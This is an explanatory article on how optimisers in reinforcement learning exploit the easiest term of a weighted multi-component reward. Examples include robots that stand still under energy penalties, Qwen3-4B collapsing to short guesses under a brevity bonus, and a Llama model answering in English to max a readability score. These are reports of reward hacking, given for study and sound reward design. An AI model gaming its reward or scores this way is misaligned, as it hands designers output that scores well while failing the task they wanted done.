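# Dominant-term exploitation: how an optimiser maximises one component of a weighted reward and neglects the others

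## What is a weighted multi-component reward, and when has one component taken over?

Dominant-term exploitation is a failure in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score for each attempt. It arises when a designer scores several qualities of the same behaviour and adds the scores together. Training then raises the total through the quality that is easiest to improve, while other qualities the designer wanted stay low or decline. A walking robot with a penalty on energy use can end up standing still, and a language model with a bonus for short answers can end up guessing. The problem occurs in both robot control and language-model training because both commonly use summed rewards.

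Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. For a robot, the situation is a set of sensor readings and the action is a set of motor commands. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the simplest description treats the whole response as one action. A *reward* function assigns a number to the behaviour the policy produces. When a task has many steps, the policy's value is the total reward it obtains on average, usually with later rewards discounted.

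Training samples behaviours from the policy, scores them, and changes the policy to make higher-scoring behaviours more likely. Each score is usually compared with an average. A behaviour's *advantage* is the amount by which its score exceeds the average for the behaviours sampled alongside it. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, averages over several responses to the same prompt. The score is this procedure's only source of information about the task.

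### Adding the components

Designers rarely want only one thing from a system. They measure each quality separately, which gives a set of *components*, r1 to rK, and they multiply each component by a weight before adding:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wK rK

Penalties enter with negative weights. Standard learning algorithms expect a single number, and the weighted sum supplies one. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies this as the method's attraction and the need to fix the weights before training as its drawback. Weights are also a simple way to express priorities.

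*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) shows that maximising R means maximising w1 times the average return from the first component, plus w2 times the average return from the second, and so on, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each pair of weights therefore sets an exchange rate between two components. With a weight of 1.0 on speed and 0.1 on smoothness, one extra unit of speed makes up for ten lost units of smoothness, whether the robot is already moving smoothly or already jerking about. The sum sets no minimum for any component. The same paper notes that there is no systematic procedure for choosing the weights, and according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even experts commonly choose them by trial and error.

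A typical robot reward has many components; the one in *CARO* (2026), for a four-legged walking robot, has fourteen. Matching the commanded velocity has a weight of 1.0, and matching the commanded turning rate has a weight of 0.5. Most of the others are penalties: −10 for exceeding the joints' limits, −1.0 for collisions, −0.01 for abrupt changes of action and −0.00001 for torque. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides such a reward into a task part and a style part, which discourages bouncing, excessive torque and sudden movements. Each component has its own units, so the weights do not rank the components by importance. For example, squared torques that sum to 2,000 reduce the *CARO* reward by 0.02, a fiftieth of what perfect velocity tracking adds.

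Language-model rewards tend to have fewer components. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a two-component reward to train models to call external software tools. The format component is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness component ranges from −3 to 3 and compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference. In the terms of *CONCUR* (2026), correctness is the *primary* component because it measures success at the task itself, and format is *auxiliary*.

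A behaviour's *reward profile* is the list of its separate scores before they are added together. Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally. A correct, long answer has the profile (1, 0), and a wrong, short answer has the profile (0, 1). Their totals are equal, so within one group of responses they receive the same advantage, and the update cannot favour the correct one. For this reason, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) recommends that evaluators track each objective individually.

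### Four signs of a takeover

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a clear example with almost exactly that reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The reward was the plain average of a correctness score, which was 1 if the final answer matched the reference, and a brevity score, which was 1 if the response had fewer than 200 tokens (word fragments). Short correct solutions existed, so a response could earn both. By the end of training, responses averaged nine tokens, enough for an answer template with a number in it. Given four attempts at each held-out problem, the model answered 22.0% of them correctly at least once, compared with 63.4% when it was trained on correctness alone with the same data and budget.

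Dominant-term exploitation has occurred when four things hold together:

1. The total reward rises during training.
2. One component approaches its maximum.
3. Another component that the designer wanted stagnates or falls.
4. The designer would reject the resulting behaviour.

Whether correctness stagnated depends on the comparison. Qwen3-4B solved only 7.6% of the problems before training, so its correctness nearly tripled in the brevity run, but it still reached only about a third of the level that the same amount of training on correctness alone achieved. The second comparison is more informative. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B stagnated by either measure. It ended the brevity run at 13.8%, level with its untrained 14.0%, while correctness-only training reached 48.1%.

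Sometimes the decline shows within a single run. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a search agent, which is a language model that queries a search engine before it answers. Its reward had five components: overlap between the answer and the reference, grounding of the answer in the retrieved text, and penalties for excess tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%. This is one person's account of their own runs and has not been peer reviewed. The run also broke down later amid overly long outputs, so it is more useful as an example of the pattern than as a measurement of it.

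The definition needs the designer's rejection, though it may seem less precise than the three measurable criteria, because without it many good policies would count as failures. A weighted sum exists to permit trade-offs, which real decisions generally require, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that credited brevity only on correct answers. Responses were 44% shorter than under correctness-only training, and success fell from 63.4% to 58.1%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how much a token costs, and the training log doesn't include either.

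Many trade-offs between components are harmless over a wide range of weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) simulated human arm movements using a reward with components for distance to the target, effort and task completion. Performance changed little across many weightings, but weighting effort too heavily made the simulated arm fail the task.

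In a simplified version of the model that Li and colleagues analyse, whether a policy of short guesses is a failure depends on the designer's values. Suppose that no response can be both right and short, and that a serious attempt at the problem succeeds with probability ρ. If the designer values a right answer at vP and a short one at vA, a serious attempt is worth ρ × vP on average and a short guess is worth vA. Giving only short guesses is therefore a failure only if ρ × vP exceeds vA. With vP = 0.9 and vA = 0.1, a model that succeeds on 90% of its attempts should attempt the problem, because an attempt is worth 0.81 and a short guess 0.1. A model that succeeds on only 10% should give the short guess, because an attempt is worth only 0.09, and a designer who dislikes that result has misstated the valuations. If both models give only short guesses, they look the same from outside, although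 only the first is failing by the designer's stated values.

### Three causes that look alike

A high total with bad behaviour can come from three different mistakes in the reward, and they need different repairs.

A component can measure the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging onto a highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average velocity. Small policy networks let the controlled car merge. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, which raised the average velocity but also lengthened the average commute.

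Another case is a reward with no component for something the designer wants. In an epidemic simulation by the same researchers, the reward covered public health and economic cost but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so the network did well on everything in the reward. Pan and colleagues class both this case and the highway as "ontological" errors, but this one is repaired by adding a component rather than by replacing a wrong measure.

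The remaining cause is a bad combination of sound components. In the mathematics experiment, the correctness check was accurate and the length check did count tokens, but adding them together caused the damage. Pan and colleagues study one form of this, which they call misweighting, where the reward has the right components in the wrong proportions. A wrong weight need not lower performance on the true objective. Five of their nine flawed rewards did lower it, but only one of the four misweighted rewards did, by penalising lane changes too little. In a separate test, longer training on a misweighted Atari game reward did eventually lower true performance. Nine hand-built cases cannot establish a base rate.

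The reward profile helps to tell the causes apart. When sound components combine badly, the profile shows the loss, as when brevity is near its maximum and correctness is low. When a measure is wrong or a component is missing, every entry can look good, and only a measurement from outside the reward reveals the loss. A single failure can also have more than one cause. Verma blames the search agent's decline on the sum, which credited good habits whether or not the answer was right. But the same account mentions "grounded-looking" citations, and the grounding score came from comparing the answer's words with the retrieved passages, which suggests a loose measure as well as a bad combination.

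### How the failure fits the definition of reward hacking

All three causes fall under reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which training optimises, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

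Their example, a robot that cleans three rooms, is a weighted sum. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1, the proxy never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). The proxy includes every room, so the weights alone cause the reversal.

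Dominant-term exploitation fits this definition, with the total R as the proxy and the designer's judgement of the whole profile as the true reward. The published figures for Qwen3-4B are enough to check how R ranks the two trained policies. For any policy, the share of right answers plus the share of short ones equals the share of responses that earn at least one component plus the share that earn both, and the average total is half this sum. After correctness-only training, 11.8% of responses were both right and short, so the average total is at most half of 1 + 0.118, or 0.559. In the brevity run, 20.7% were both. The mean length was nine tokens, so at most about 5% of those responses can have reached 200 tokens, which puts the average total at 0.578 or more. The guessing policy from the brevity run therefore has the higher average total, although anyone who wants the problems solved would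 rank it lower.

The comparison between two policies matters because reward hacking is also defined more loosely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as optimisation that lowers true performance. If that means lower than at the start of training, the Qwen3-4B run would not count, because its correctness ended above its starting level.

However, hackability is too broad to serve as a diagnosis. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all probabilistic policies are considered, a proxy and a true reward will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any sum with slightly wrong weights is therefore hackable, including sums that train well, and Skalse and colleagues themselves stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Li and colleagues use the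 narrower term multi-reward hacking only when every policy that maximises the total is worse, by the true reward, than some policy with a lower total. This condition still describes only the policies that maximise the total. Whether training moves towards them depends on which behaviours the policy already produces and on how their scores differ.

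## Why does a robot penalised for energy use learn to stand still?

A robot that stands still under an energy penalty may have found the policy with the highest total reward. Standing is then the *true optimum*, because under the designer's weights no way of walking scores as high. Alternatively, the robot may be in a *training trap*, where walking would score higher but training never reaches it because the robot starts out clumsy and every small improvement within its reach involves moving less. The two look the same on video, but fixing a true optimum requires changing the reward, while a trap may need only a change to how the robot is trained.

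### An invented example

Suppose a robot earns v − λE at each step, where v is its forward speed, E is the energy it uses and λ is the weight on energy. Walking at speed v uses 2 + v² units of energy, and standing uses none. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

A robot walking at speed v earns v − λ(2 + v²). This reward is highest at v = 1/(2λ), where it equals 1/(4λ) − 2λ. Standing earns 0, so the best walk beats standing when λ is below about 0.354, and above that value standing is the true optimum.

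At the start of training, however, the robot can't walk. Suppose it flails, moving forward at a speed of 0.1 and using 3 units of energy. Flailing earns 0.1 − 3λ, which is less than standing earns once λ exceeds about 0.033. So for λ between 0.033 and 0.354, walking is the best policy, but a robot that can't yet walk earns more by standing still than by flailing.

| λ | Best walk | Flailing | Standing | Best policy | What a beginner gains from |
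|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.27 | 0.01 | 0 | walking | moving |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | −0.5 | 0 | walking | standing |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0 | standing | standing |

Suppose λ = 0.2 and the untrained policy flails in half of its attempts and stands still in the other half. The average reward is −0.25, so standing has an advantage of 0.25 and flailing an advantage of −0.25. The update makes standing more likely, so the next batch contains less flailing and therefore fewer of the movements from which a walk could develop. Walking would earn 0.85, but that reward doesn't affect the updates because the robot has never walked during training.

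Getting better at moving would also raise the reward. If the robot improved along a straight line from flailing to the best walk at λ = 0.2, which has a speed of 2.5 and uses 8.25 units of energy, its reward would rise all the way. But it would have to cover 37% of that line before the reward for moving exceeded the reward for standing still. Moving less raises the reward immediately and takes no skill, so low energy use is the easier component to improve.

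### What a bonus for staying upright does

Many simulations end an episode when the robot falls, which gives the robot another way to avoid the penalty. At λ = 0.2 the flailing robot loses 0.5 at every step, so it loses least by falling over at once. Designers commonly respond by adding a fixed bonus for each step the robot stays up. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) includes one for this reason, as does *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which sets the bonus at 200 in an energy measure that otherwise penalises the robot by at least 42 per step for running its battery.

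In the invented example, a bonus of 1 raises the reward for flailing to 0.5 per step, so the robot no longer gains by falling at once. The bonus also raises the reward for standing to 1 and for the best walk to 1.85. The gap between these two is still 0.85, so for a robot that never falls, the bonus does not affect the choice between walking and standing, and the threshold for λ stays at 0.354.

A robot that is still learning does fall, though. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting, a robot that stands still with a bonus of 1 per step collects 1,000. One that walks as well as possible but falls after T steps collects 1.85 × T, so it has to stay up for 541 steps to beat standing. With a bonus of 4, it has to stay up for 825. Without a bonus, standing would score zero, and even a short stretch of good walking would score more. The bonus therefore prevents early falling but makes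 it harder for the robot to progress from standing to walking.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, gave a four-legged robot a bonus of 20 times its target speed and a penalty of 20 for each metre per second by which it missed that speed. The two cancel exactly when the robot stands still. The energy penalty is also zero then, because they measured energy as torque multiplied by joint velocity, so standing still gives a total reward of zero. Their trained gait for a target of 0.375 m/s moved at 0.353 m/s in simulation and used 30.7 units of energy per metre. If those units are joules, the gait's reward is about 6.6 per step before small penalties for drifting and turning. Standing still was far from optimal under these weights, and the robot learned to walk.

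### Training traps, and two ways around them

The best evidence that training can get stuck on standing still comes from Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*. They trained simulated characters to reach a target speed, with penalties for speed error, leaning, sideways drift and torque, and a bonus for not falling. When they trained a two-legged character and a full humanoid directly on this reward, the characters typically learned to stand still or to fall slowly.

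Judging by the published weights, walking was almost certainly a better policy than standing still, but direct training did not find it. For the two-legged character with a target of 1 m/s, the bonus was 4, the weight on speed error was 3 and the weight on torque was 0.4. Standing still earns at most 4 − 3 = 1 per step. The walk that Yu and colleagues eventually obtained had an average torque magnitude of 2.01, which reduces the reward by 0.8 and leaves 3.2. The remaining penalties, for leaning, drift and small speed errors, would have to total 2.2 per step before walking earned as little as standing.

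The same arithmetic may also explain why some characters fell instead. For running at 5 m/s, the bonus was 7, and the target speed started at zero and rose by 2 m/s each second. A character that stands still earns a positive reward until the target passes 2.33 m/s, a little over a second into the episode. After that it loses up to 8 per step, so a character that can't run earns the most by staying up for about a second and then falling.

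Yu and colleagues kept the character from learning to stand still by physically assisting it. A simulated spring at the pelvis stopped it from toppling sideways, a second force pushed it towards the target speed, and both faded to zero during training. The reward function stayed the same throughout. In the invented example, a push that raises the flailing robot's speed from 0.1 to 1 changes its reward at λ = 0.2 from −0.5 to 0.4, so moving earns more than standing from the first update.

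Yu and colleagues weakened the assistance only once the character could stay balanced for six seconds and earn at least 70% of the reward that the first, fully assisted policy had earned. They added the second condition because a character could have passed the balance test by standing still. They also tried placing the character between two walls and moving the walls apart during training, but this failed. The character learned to lean on a wall, and it leaned further as the gap widened until it fell.

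They also tried cutting the energy weight from 0.4 to 0.1 instead of giving assistance. The two-legged character then walked without falling, but jerkily, with an average torque magnitude of 5.96. That is twice the 2.98 of a character trained with assistance at the full weight, and about three times the 2.01 of one that also had a training term for left-right symmetry. The lower weight kept the character from learning to stand still, but it also removed much of the energy saving the penalty was meant to produce.

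In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg, with weaker penalties at the start rather than physical assistance. They noted that low penalties on torque and joint velocity produce unnatural motion, while high ones produce standing. They explained the standing as a local minimum of cost, meaning a behaviour that is better than any similar behaviour but not necessarily the best overall. Standing may also be easy to find because the policy outputs target positions for the joints, and they point out that such a policy already stands before any training.

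Their remedy is to multiply every penalty except the one for the task itself by a common factor. They start the factor at 0.3 and raise it to the power 0.997 after each training iteration, so it reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations and 0.90 after about 800. The robot first learns to follow speed commands and only later has to do so smoothly and with little energy. The trained controller still used less mechanical power than the best existing controller given the same commands, averaging 78.1 W against 97.3 W, and it followed the commands more accurately.

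How low the factor must start depends on the task. In the invented example, a starting factor of 0.3 and a final weight of 0.2 give a starting weight of 0.06, at which flailing still earns less than standing. For flailing to earn more, the factor would have to start below one sixth. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the starting value with a quick test, checking whether the robot tended to stand still in the first hundred iterations.

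Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) met the same failure in *RMA* with a smaller four-legged robot. Their reward included up to 7 per step for moving forward at 0.35 m/s or faster, and its nine other components were penalties, mostly on movement or effort. When trained directly on this sum, the robot stayed in place. It learned to walk when they started with very small penalties and raised them on a fixed schedule, as Hwangbo and colleagues had done. *TransCurriculum* (2026) uses that schedule as one of its baselines.

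A robot that still walks at the end of such a schedule may never have been trapped in standing still, because the schedule can itself trap a robot in walking. At λ = 0.5 in the invented example, the best walking speed is 1, which earns −0.5, while standing earns 0. But a robot that slows down slightly from that speed earns less, since any movement uses at least 2 units of energy. A robot that learned to walk under a low weight could therefore keep walking after the weight reached 0.5, even though standing had become the optimum. The designer would then get walking from a reward that favours standing, and the robot could stop walking if it explored more later in training. Comparing the total rewards for walking and standing under the final weights, as with the figures from Yu and colleagues, shows whether standing still was a trap.

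Another way to remove the beginner's disadvantage is to add the penalty only once the robot has the skill. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) trained one policy without an energy penalty, then continued training five copies of it on the same budget, with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In episodes where the robot climbed one step, average energy use fell steadily, from 740 J at a weight of 0 to 505 J at 8. Reliability dropped early, then held steady until the penalty became large. Because all five copies started with the same skill, the lost reliability is more likely to result from saving energy than from a failure to learn. The paper compared energy only between episodes with the same number of steps climbed, since a policy that climbs less would otherwise look efficient.

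### When standing really is the best policy

Fading assistance and phased penalties leave the final reward unchanged, so they can't make walking the best policy if standing still scores higher under the final weights. Mahankali and colleagues describe this case, in which a policy can maximise the weighted total by using very little energy and ignoring the task.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, measured the largest energy weight at which a simulated four-legged robot still tracked its target speed closely. They trained policies at sixteen speeds from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s, with eleven weights at each speed. When the weight was too large, the robot tended not to move, and the largest workable weight fell as the target speed rose.

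Their formula for the reward predicts such a pattern. The speed component is 1 for perfect tracking and e⁻³, or about 0.05, for standing still. The energy component is 1 for standing still and e^(−P/800) for a gait whose joints use power P. Standing therefore beats perfect tracking when the energy weight exceeds

0.95 / (1 − e^(−P/800)).

For a gait with P = 200 the threshold is 4.3, and for one with P = 400 it is 2.4. Faster gaits generally need more power, so the threshold falls with speed. The formula implies that no weight below 0.95 can make standing better than perfect tracking, however much power the gait uses. This fits their finding that, among the fixed weights they compared across all speeds, only 0.9 let the robot track about as accurately as a weight they adjusted to the commanded speed. The robot used considerably more energy with the fixed weight of 0.9.

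These results favour the true-optimum explanation but do not establish it. Fast gaits are probably also harder to learn, and a trap that is harder to escape when the gait is harder to learn would produce the same downward trend.

Discounting can make waiting optimal even if the weights are reasonable. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received its task reward only at the end of an episode, for being at a target location, but was penalised throughout, more heavily while it walked. It learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. The task reward comes at the same time whether the robot moves early or late, but discounting shrinks later penalties. With an illustrative discount of 1% per step, a penalty 200 steps from now counts for 13% of the same penalty today. Better training would only have made the robot time its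 run more precisely. The researchers instead changed the reward, adding a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

### The dog that crawls

In other cases both explanations fit. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, trained a simulated dog to run, penalising it by λ times the sum of the absolute torques at its joints. The dog's task score was similar at λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.01, but at λ = 0.1 it crawled and scored poorly. However, λ = 0.1 worked well when the same dog learned to walk, and 0.01 and 0.1 worked equally well for a humanoid learning to sit.

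Running takes more effort than walking, so the weight at which low effort becomes the true optimum should be lower for running. In the invented example, raising the fixed effort of moving from 2 to 8 lowers the threshold from 0.354 to 0.177, so a weight of 0.2 goes from favouring walking to favouring standing. But a running gait may also take longer to discover, which would make a trap more likely. Comparing a running dog's total at λ = 0.1 with the crawling dog's would decide between these explanations. Peri and colleagues' gradient-projection method produces suitable runners, with high task scores and low torque. If one of them had the higher total, the crawl would be a trap.

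The dog probably crawls rather than stands because of how the reward measures energy. Under the measure Fu and colleagues used, standing incurs no penalty, however hard the motors work to hold the robot up. A torque penalty does penalise a standing robot for supporting its own weight, and a lower posture can reduce that penalty. In humanoid tasks, one of the comparison methods Peri and colleagues tested reduced torque so far that the robot fell over. Designers who watch only for standing still could miss this kind of degenerate policy.

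Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*, give the problem as a reason for planning footsteps geometrically. They write that heavy weights on energy often lead to local optima in which the robot ignores speed commands or avoids moving entirely. This is an introductory remark, not an experimental result, so it is better evidence that practitioners run into the problem than that local optima cause it. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training failed when the weight on power loss exceeded 10, which is consistent with either explanation. Weights of 3 to 4 saved more than 30% of the power but made speed tracking slightly less accurate.

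An energy penalty doesn't always cause problems. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) trained a small four-legged robot with a reward of distance travelled minus weighted energy use, and left the weight untuned at 0.008 because learning worked over a wide range of values. The penalty can also help with the task. Mahankali and colleagues found that robots trained with their standard method tracked speed poorly on rough ground without an energy term and better with one, possibly because the penalty improved exploration.

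## What decides which component the optimiser pursues?

How strongly training pursues a component depends only partly on its weight. At an energy weight of 0.2, the invented robot's early updates favoured standing, although walking was the best policy. The strength of the pursuit also depends on how much the component varies among the sampled behaviours, how often it varies at all, and how hard it is to earn.

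### Effective weight

GRPO makes these influences easy to calculate. For each response in a prompt's group it computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's total rewards spread around their mean. A component that every response earns raises each total and the mean by the same amount, so it has no effect on the advantages, even with a weight of 100.

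A component with weight w and score r contributes w × (r − the group's mean score on that component) to the numerator of this fraction, and the denominator is the same for all components. The typical size of a component's contribution is therefore proportional to its *effective weight*, w × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that component's scores.

If the components are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared effective weights. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, in this case and for very large groups, the correlation between each component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. When the components are weighted, this becomes the effective weight divided by the standard deviation of the total.

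Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while format has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives effective weights of 0.045 for correctness and 0.05 for format. The total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.067, so the correlation with the advantage is 0.67 for correctness and 0.74 for format. Format therefore has slightly more influence than correctness, even though its weight is only a ninth as large.

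Such numbers can easily occur early in training. If a component is scored 0 or 1 and a share p of responses score 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when half the responses score 1 and about 0.05 when one in 400 does.

Correlations between components also affect which one the optimiser pursues. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that the variance of the total reward includes the covariances between components as well as their separate variances. The general formula from Ichihara and colleagues implies that the optimiser can drive down a component with a small effective weight, not just neglect it. With effective weights of 0.02 for correctness and 0.05 for brevity, correctness correlates negatively with the advantage once its correlation with brevity falls below −0.4, so correct responses receive lower advantages on average than wrong ones.

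### Components that rarely vary

A rare component affects the update in only some groups, which its average standard deviation doesn't show. If every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, correctness has no effect on that group's update. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore tracks the share of prompts whose groups show any variation in reward. For a component that each response earns with probability p, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. In groups of eight, that probability is 99% when p is 0.5 and 8% when p is 0.01.

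*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which only 21 of 6,000 responses scored above zero under a strict pass/fail reward. Some responses that met nearly all the criteria scored zero. The responses were in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could have produced a learning signal. With two graded rewards, 62.2% of responses scored above zero.

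When no response in a group earns a rare reward component, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the sizes of the other weights largely irrelevant. In the example above, where one response in 400 is correct, 98% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Suppose four of the responses in such a group have the right format. Those four each score 0.1 and the others score 0, so the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same with a format weight of 0.01. The higher weight on correctness therefore affects only the 2% of groups that contain a correct answer.

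A component that nearly every response earns also varies in few groups, but its influence does not fade smoothly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that this influence can remain substantial as long as the component's scores still vary within groups. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is badly formatted, the badly formatted answer receives an advantage of about −2.6.

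### How difficulty enters the update

Li and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which one GRPO update changes the preference for a behaviour in proportion to the sum of the advantages of the samples that show it. Few samples contribute to a hard component's sum, which adds to the disadvantage of its small standard deviation.

In the same example, a lone correct answer in a group of eight receives an advantage of about 2.6, well above the +1 that a correctly formatted answer typically receives in the other groups, but only 2% of groups contain one. If format and correctness are independent, the average push towards correctly formatted answers is about 70 times the push towards correct ones, even though format has a weight of 0.1 and correctness has a weight of 0.9.

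*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a related argument about rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for grading an answer. A medical rubric can give the same reward for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care as for reminding them to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have, while the model can learn to give the reminder with almost no training. The paper's argument is about the reward and does not prove where training ends up.

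The researchers also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it received substantial reward, while naming only the topic received none. A policy could therefore raise its score by mentioning more concrete items without improving its reasoning.

### Tests of the role of variation

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of variation in a bandit, a simple learning problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among fixed options, called arms. Each of the 50 arms had its own average reward, and each choice gave the policy three reward components. The components differed in their random noise, which had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 (a figure caption gives these numbers as variances). The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest component from the one with the middle noise level,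 so the two partly conflicted.

GRPO, sampling eight choices at a time, learned the two less variable components slowly or not at all. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, had the same problem. A version that rescaled each component separately learned all three.

This supports the claim that variation determines influence, but the bandit is not a case of dominant-term exploitation. All three components depend on the same average for each arm, so an arm that is better on one is better on all in the long run. The noisy component hid the differences between arms. When a policy samples the arms evenly, the noise in the summed reward is about three times as large as the spread of the arms' average totals. A policy using only the least variable component would have found the best arm almost immediately.

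In their translation experiment, the optimiser came closer to pursuing one component at the expense of the other. They trained language models to translate English into Japanese, using a reward that added a learned score for translation quality to a score for readability. The readability score varied more. With a Japanese model called Sarashina, GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 while quality fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Increasing the group size, the number of responses per prompt, from two to six made this worse, with readability rising from 0.77 to 0.87 and quality falling from 0.67 to 0.64.

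The takeover did not occur when the researchers instead rescaled both scores using means and standard deviations measured beforehand. Since the components were the same, their relative scale was at least part of the cause.

The readability score was also a poor measure of Japanese readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in English, and one of its English answers scored 0.99. In a similar English-to-Chinese task, adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut the share of non-Chinese responses from 68.7% to 1.2%. Training favoured readability so strongly because the score varied widely, and the model ended up answering in English because English text could also score highly.

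### How an early lead can last

Effective weights change as the policy changes, and an early gain in an easy component can reduce the later influence of a hard one. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, weighting correctness, format and length equally. The length component was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, the generation limit.

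Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Responses also became much shorter.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the collapse begins because a correct answer that fails on format and length earns the same total reward as a wrong one that satisfies only the format. Early training therefore moves towards the components that are easiest to improve. Short, well-formatted wrong answers then fill the groups, and correct answers become too rare for the comparison within each group to reinforce them.

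The share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers depends on how the successes are spread over the prompts. If accuracy were 9% on every prompt, 53% of groups of eight would contain both. If the model instead solved a tenth of the prompts 90% of the time and never solved the rest, only about 6% would. Correctness would then have very little influence, although average accuracy is the same.

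The 3,000-token cutoff also favoured guessing. A response that reaches it earns nothing for length, loses the format component because it never closes the required tags, and usually contains no final answer. Suppose a completed attempt is right 60% of the time and a guess 9% of the time, and both meet the format and length requirements. The completed attempt earns 2.6 on average and the guess 2.09, so serious attempts earn more than guesses only if the model completes more than about 80% of them in time.

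Training lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Training with the same reward weights raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%. The weaker model had little accuracy to lose, and the format and length rewards did not stop it from improving.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models with equal weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, as scored by a learned reward model. These three scores were highly correlated, and the optimiser did not pursue one at the expense of the others. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all three rose, from between 55 and 63 to between 77 and 81 out of 100.

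### What separates a passing phase from a lasting one

Liu and colleagues also found that one component dominated early in training, but this was partly temporary. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics with equal weights on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which standardises each component separately. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

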